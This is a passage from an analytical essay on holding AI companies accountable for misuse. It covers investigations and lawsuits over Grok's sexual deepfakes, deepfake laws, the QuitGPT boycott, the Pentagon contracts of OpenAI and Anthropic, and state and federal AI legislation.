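Regulators were much slower to reach conclusions than X was to change its product. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its latest update on 14 October and had made no finding against X. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, and promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site. The UK's Information Commissioner has also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

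The European Commission opened a formal investigation in early 2026, and it was still open on 3 December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) points out that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. One report classed the spread of child abuse images on X as a "low risk item". A platform that can choose which of its products to assess can leave out the most dangerous one, and Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that out.

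In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Both argue that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The total would depend on what the courts count as one violation.

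Victims have also sued, including Al-Khatahtbeh on 18 November. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes a girl who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause another proposed class action or move it to Texas. The women suing in that case may remain anonymous.

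These cases may settle how much responsibility a company has for pictures its users request. X answered in November that users had deliberately got around its safeguards. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI itself sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised pictures of adults and children.

X's defence may be fair for some later cases, but it doesn't describe early January well, when a plain request was enough. The user who asks for the picture does wrong, but X still shares the blame, because Grok makes and posts the picture and X had shown within two weeks that it could stop many such requests from succeeding.

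### New laws on sexual deepfakes

The EU responded by banning AI systems that make child abuse material or realistic sexual pictures, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban, which is part of the AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban also reaches beyond apps built for undressing people. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that companies can't sell AI systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against making such material, such as ways to detect abuse.

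The ban closes part of the gap that had left Grok's website outside the rules for platforms. But it covers pictures of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures that started the scandal may still be legal. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to explicit material miss other humiliating pictures, such as those edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

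An EU directive on violence against women requires countries to punish people who make sexual deepfakes, but only if they also make the pictures accessible to many people. AI Forensics wants countries to drop that condition, which would protect anyone who keeps the pictures or shows them only to a few friends.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

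There is less evidence that such laws work against people and websites that specialise in this material. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro which found that a new US regulation didn't reduce activity on three forums where people made sexual deepfakes. The day after the European ban began, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU. One day is too soon to judge a law, but regulators will probably find it harder to enforce against these sites than against X, a large company with revenue to lose and offices they can contact. The owner of an undressing website may be anonymous and able to reopen it under another name.

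## Boycotts, refusals and laws

### The QuitGPT boycott

Regulators, researchers and journalists pressured X over Grok. Customers can also pressure an AI company by boycotting it. The best-known attempt is the QuitGPT campaign against ChatGPT.

The QuitGPT boycott began in early 2026 over politics. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. Organisers also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants' CVs with a tool built on an OpenAI model. By then, about 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions.

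By late February the QuitGPT campaign claimed about 700,000 supporters. On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had broken down. Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Farrant (2026) reported on 2 March that QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million supporters, and within days FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported a claim of 2.5 million. The organisers later gave a figure of 4.5 million in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing.

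Nobody outside the campaign has verified these totals, which count someone who cancelled a subscription the same as someone who shared a post about the boycott and kept using ChatGPT. Psst.org's introduction to the interview credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel, but the organisers estimate only about 200,000 cancellations. They also claim that these cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly, so no market price could show such a fall.

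Even at face value, the numbers are small. Four million people would be about 0.4% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users at the time. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reports that OpenAI was aiming for $30 billion in revenue in 2026. If all 200,000 who cancelled had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year, or about 0.16% of that target. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. That total may include users of its other products, but if the two figures are comparable, OpenAI gained about 75 users for every person who had joined the boycott.

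### What independent data show

The research firm Sensor Tower did detect a reaction, according to Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%.

The 295% figure is the increase in the number of deletions, which many readers probably mistook for something much larger. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, a 295% rise means about four in 10,000 did. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday but was soon only about 2% below its level of a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on the Monday.

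The increase in deletions continued through April. Futurism cites Sensor Tower data showing that deletions were 413% higher in March than in March 2025, and 132% higher in April than a year before. Part of this must come from growth in the app's user base, because an app with more users has more people who can delete it.

Market share is a better test of whether the boycott did lasting damage. The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily US users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. That is about 2.5 percentage points a month, and nearly all of the decline came before the Pentagon deal. The May edition reports a fall from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, or about 2.4 points a month. ChatGPT was therefore losing share about as fast before the boycott took off as afterwards. The decline might have slowed without the boycott,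 but these figures give no evidence of that.

Claude's share of daily US users rose much more sharply, from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April. In March, Apptopia attributed Claude's success so far largely to a better product and advertising, and noted that the app had been climbing since late January. But most of the rise came after that assessment, when the dispute had already made Claude famous. Claude gained more share than ChatGPT lost, so some of its gain must have come from other apps.

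The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports an analysis of card transactions by 28 million Americans, in which the number of people paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and mid-May. Sign-ups jumped in March, and growth continued after that. Some of these people had probably left ChatGPT in protest, but card records don't show why people signed up.

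### When boycotts work

A boycott can succeed without reducing a company's sales much. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes Brayden King's study of 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005, about 25% of which won a concession. The share price of a targeted company fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national press coverage. King looked only at boycotts covered by five major newspapers, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably much lower.

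According to Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King found that the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much media attention it gets, rather than how many people sign up or stop buying. Many people who denounce a company keep buying from it, and others were never its customers, such as King's example of animal rights activists who boycott KFC.

Later research on sales also found small effects. University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) summarises work by Danye Wang and colleagues, who used card payments and shop visits to study more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. After bad publicity about a company's social or environmental conduct, business nearly always returned to normal within six weeks. In many places, new shoppers replaced those who stayed away. Most of these companies faced bad news rather than an organised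 boycott, which might have lasted longer.

Boycotts sometimes bring in customers. In 2020, after the head of the food company Goya praised Donald Trump, opponents called for a boycott and supporters urged people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) found that sales rose by 22%, though the gain disappeared within three weeks. Latino shoppers, Goya's main customers, did not significantly cut their purchases.

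Bud Light, an American beer, is the usual counterexample. Conservatives boycotted it in 2023 over a promotion with a transgender influencer, and its sales fell steeply for months. Wong and Ritchey (2025), in *How do you measure the effectiveness of a consumer boycott?*, report Jura Liaukonyte's explanation that a boycott hurts sales most when the company has offended its core customers and they can easily buy something similar. Bud Light drinkers could pick up another cheap beer from the same shelf.

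ChatGPT meets the second condition fairly well, since several rivals are free and about as good. But TechRadar points out that people who have built ChatGPT into their work give up more than a beer drinker does. Apptopia's data on AI apps in general show that about half of the lightest users stop using AI in any given month, while almost none of the heaviest do. A boycott may therefore attract mainly people who were likely to leave anyway, and OpenAI would have trouble telling protesters from other users who leave.

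### What OpenAI changed in its contract

OpenAI did make one concession quickly. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets out the contract. The original text allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording:

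- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- The ban includes tracking people with personal data bought from companies.
- Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency may not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The part about bought data closes a gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the first version would have let the Pentagon analyse location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers. An analyst with a powerful model could use such records to work out who had attended a protest and where they slept that night.

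The new wording forbids only "deliberate" tracking, so officers who collect Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners could argue that they hadn't done so deliberately. It also gives foreigners no protection. The clause on weapons is unchanged and requires human control only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy does. OpenAI answers some of these criticisms by saying that the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, and that it runs the models on its own cloud, where its classifiers and security-cleared staff can detect violations. Because the work is classified, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how well this monitoring works.

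It is hard to say how much credit the boycott deserves, because journalists, civil liberties groups and OpenAI's own staff were objecting at the same time. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon to rework the deal after a widespread backlash, and Altman told employees that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By then people had been deleting the app in unusual numbers for three days. Cancellations over so short a period can't have made much difference to OpenAI's revenue, so if customers influenced the decision, it was probably through bad publicity, as King's research would suggest.

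The concession partly matches one of QuitGPT's demands. The organisers want OpenAI to ban the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and its executives to stop funding Trump and the technology industry's political funds. They say they will continue until OpenAI meets these demands and somebody has verified it. None of the demands concerns scams, hacking or fake nudes, so even complete success would not affect most kinds of misuse.

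### DeepNude and YOLO

A supplier can refuse to provide a tool. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer started selling DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It cost $50, and a free version put a large watermark on the pictures. Samantha Cole reported on it for the technology site *Motherboard*, and the programmer withdrew it within about a day, writing that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high".

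By then, buyers had their own copies. The programmer predicted that some would spread, and they soon appeared on file-sharing sites and chat servers. GitHub took down several versions. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues found in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) that DeepNude's makers had also sold the rights to it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 in July. A year later, the same research group investigated a network on the messaging app Telegram whose undressing bot seemed to use DeepNude's software. People there had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

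The withdrawal of DeepNude was therefore less of a refusal than it first appeared. It closed the official shop, which may have put off a few casual users, but it couldn't remove the copies, and the sale gave the program to someone else. Never releasing DeepNude would have achieved more, though others could have written something similar.

As a graduate student at the University of Washington, Joseph Redmon was the lead creator of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in images fast enough to work on live video. Such a program can help cars avoid pedestrians and drones find targets. In February 2020, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore".

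Two months later, Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao published *YOLOv4* (2020). The model was about 10% more accurate and 12% faster than Redmon's last version. The company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June, and new versions have followed since. Redmon had published his last version in 2018 and put his code online for anyone to use, so his successors didn't need his help or permission.

Redmon's decision probably had no effect on how many people use object detection for surveillance or weapons. But it ended his own part in the work, which matters on an account of complicity like Kutz's. It also started much discussion among researchers, and some may have chosen other subjects as a result, but nobody has counted them.

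### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a military supplier when it refused the Pentagon's terms, having signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where staff used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis.

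The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would accept this only with exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). He objected partly on technical grounds, because he considered current models too unreliable to control weapons without a human.

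The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

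Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, because it had a substitute in OpenAI within hours. But OpenAI also set conditions. It says it shares both of Anthropic's limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The original contract gave weaker protection than that suggests, and OpenAI tightened it only after the dispute had made surveillance a public issue. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, there would probably have been no public argument and no clause about data brokers.

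This is a better result than Redmon or DeepNude's maker achieved, for two reasons. Anthropic still decided who could have its newest models, while Redmon and DeepNude's maker stopped only after releasing software that anyone could copy. Anthropic's customer also needed a supplier willing to defend the deal in public, whereas an anonymous person who downloads an undressing program doesn't have to persuade anyone.

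The refusal could also make future refusals rarer. Other suppliers have seen the government punish a company for insisting on limits, and an appeals court has let part of the punishment stand, but they have also seen that company gain customers. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, and Alberto puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time at $20 billion. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military could hardly afford to refuse.

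### Pressure from employees

Employees have sometimes made a company refuse work. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the case of Project Maven, a contract under which Google used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

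Those 4,000 people were about one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, and far fewer than QuitGPT claims to have recruited. A company can replace a lost subscriber with a little advertising, but experienced AI researchers are scarce and know what the company is building. QuitGPT's organisers also say workers have "immense power to change policy from within".

But the success didn't last. Other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with Maven, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Customers have also guarded against boycotts. Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, bars the companies from halting services because of a boycott. Hundreds of workers have protested, but the companies have kept the contract. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 more than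 100 Google workers asked for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Google's Gemini models.

### What the state laws require

A boycott or a refusal affects one company at a time, and rivals can take that company's business, whereas a law can bind all of them. Three American states have passed laws on developers of the most advanced models, and these laws apply mainly to very large companies.

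California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

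New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes furthest by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Independent audits matter because a company may be lenient in judging whether it has followed its own framework.

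These laws cover misuse by third parties only when it could be catastrophic. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is plainly misuse. It also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step may not qualify, even if the damage is enormous.

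Most of the cases in AI companies' misuse reports would not meet SB 53's definition. The Malian surveillance system, the invented people on dating apps and the theft of passenger records all harmed or endangered many people, but none clearly meets it. Some laws on sexual deepfakes go further in one respect, by punishing the person who makes or publishes the picture.

These laws mostly don't cover small developers either. Somebody who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and uploads the result hasn't trained a frontier model and doesn't have $500 million in revenue. The original developer may have to assess the danger before releasing the weights, but SB 53 lets that developer decide how much risk is acceptable. California's and New York's laws also give victims no new right to sue for misuse, although legal liability was the most popular of the measures Anthropic asked Americans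 about.

### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main differences | Status |
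|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposed bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some harm to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

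The power to block a model could do more against misuse than anything in the state laws. It would matter most for open weights, which a regulator can't recall after release, so approval in advance, as in the MONITOR Act, would suit these models best. But a foreign company could publish its weights abroad, and Americans could download them unless the government also acted against the sites that host them.

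The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers a model's *unintended* actions against third parties, so it may not cover deliberate misuse. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers when its user only wanted a report, the hospital could presumably hold the developer responsible. But if the user ordered the break-in, the developer could argue that the action was intended and the rule didn't apply. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

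Any of these proposals would need support from both parties to survive a presidential veto. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### Who got the state laws passed

Before California passed its law, SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter to sign it. Newsom vetoed it, but then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

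Employees had also drawn attention to the problem that SB 53's whistleblower rules address. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. Encode, a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, was one of SB 53's sponsors, which means it formally backed the bill and helped promote it. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. We cannot separate the influence of each, but a few dozen people with inside knowledge or great persistence clearly played a part.

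The New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million.

Campaigners have also had some influence on Congress. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating there, which would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

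Opponents of AI regulation have far more money than the boycotters. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* repeats QuitGPT's claim that Brockman contributed half of the $100 million held by Leading the Future, a political fund that tries to stop states from regulating AI. If 200,000 people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would take about a year to lose as much as Brockman gave. His political donations are personal, so that loss wouldn't directly reduce them. A subscriber who wants stricter laws may do more good by giving the $20 a month to a group that campaigns for them.
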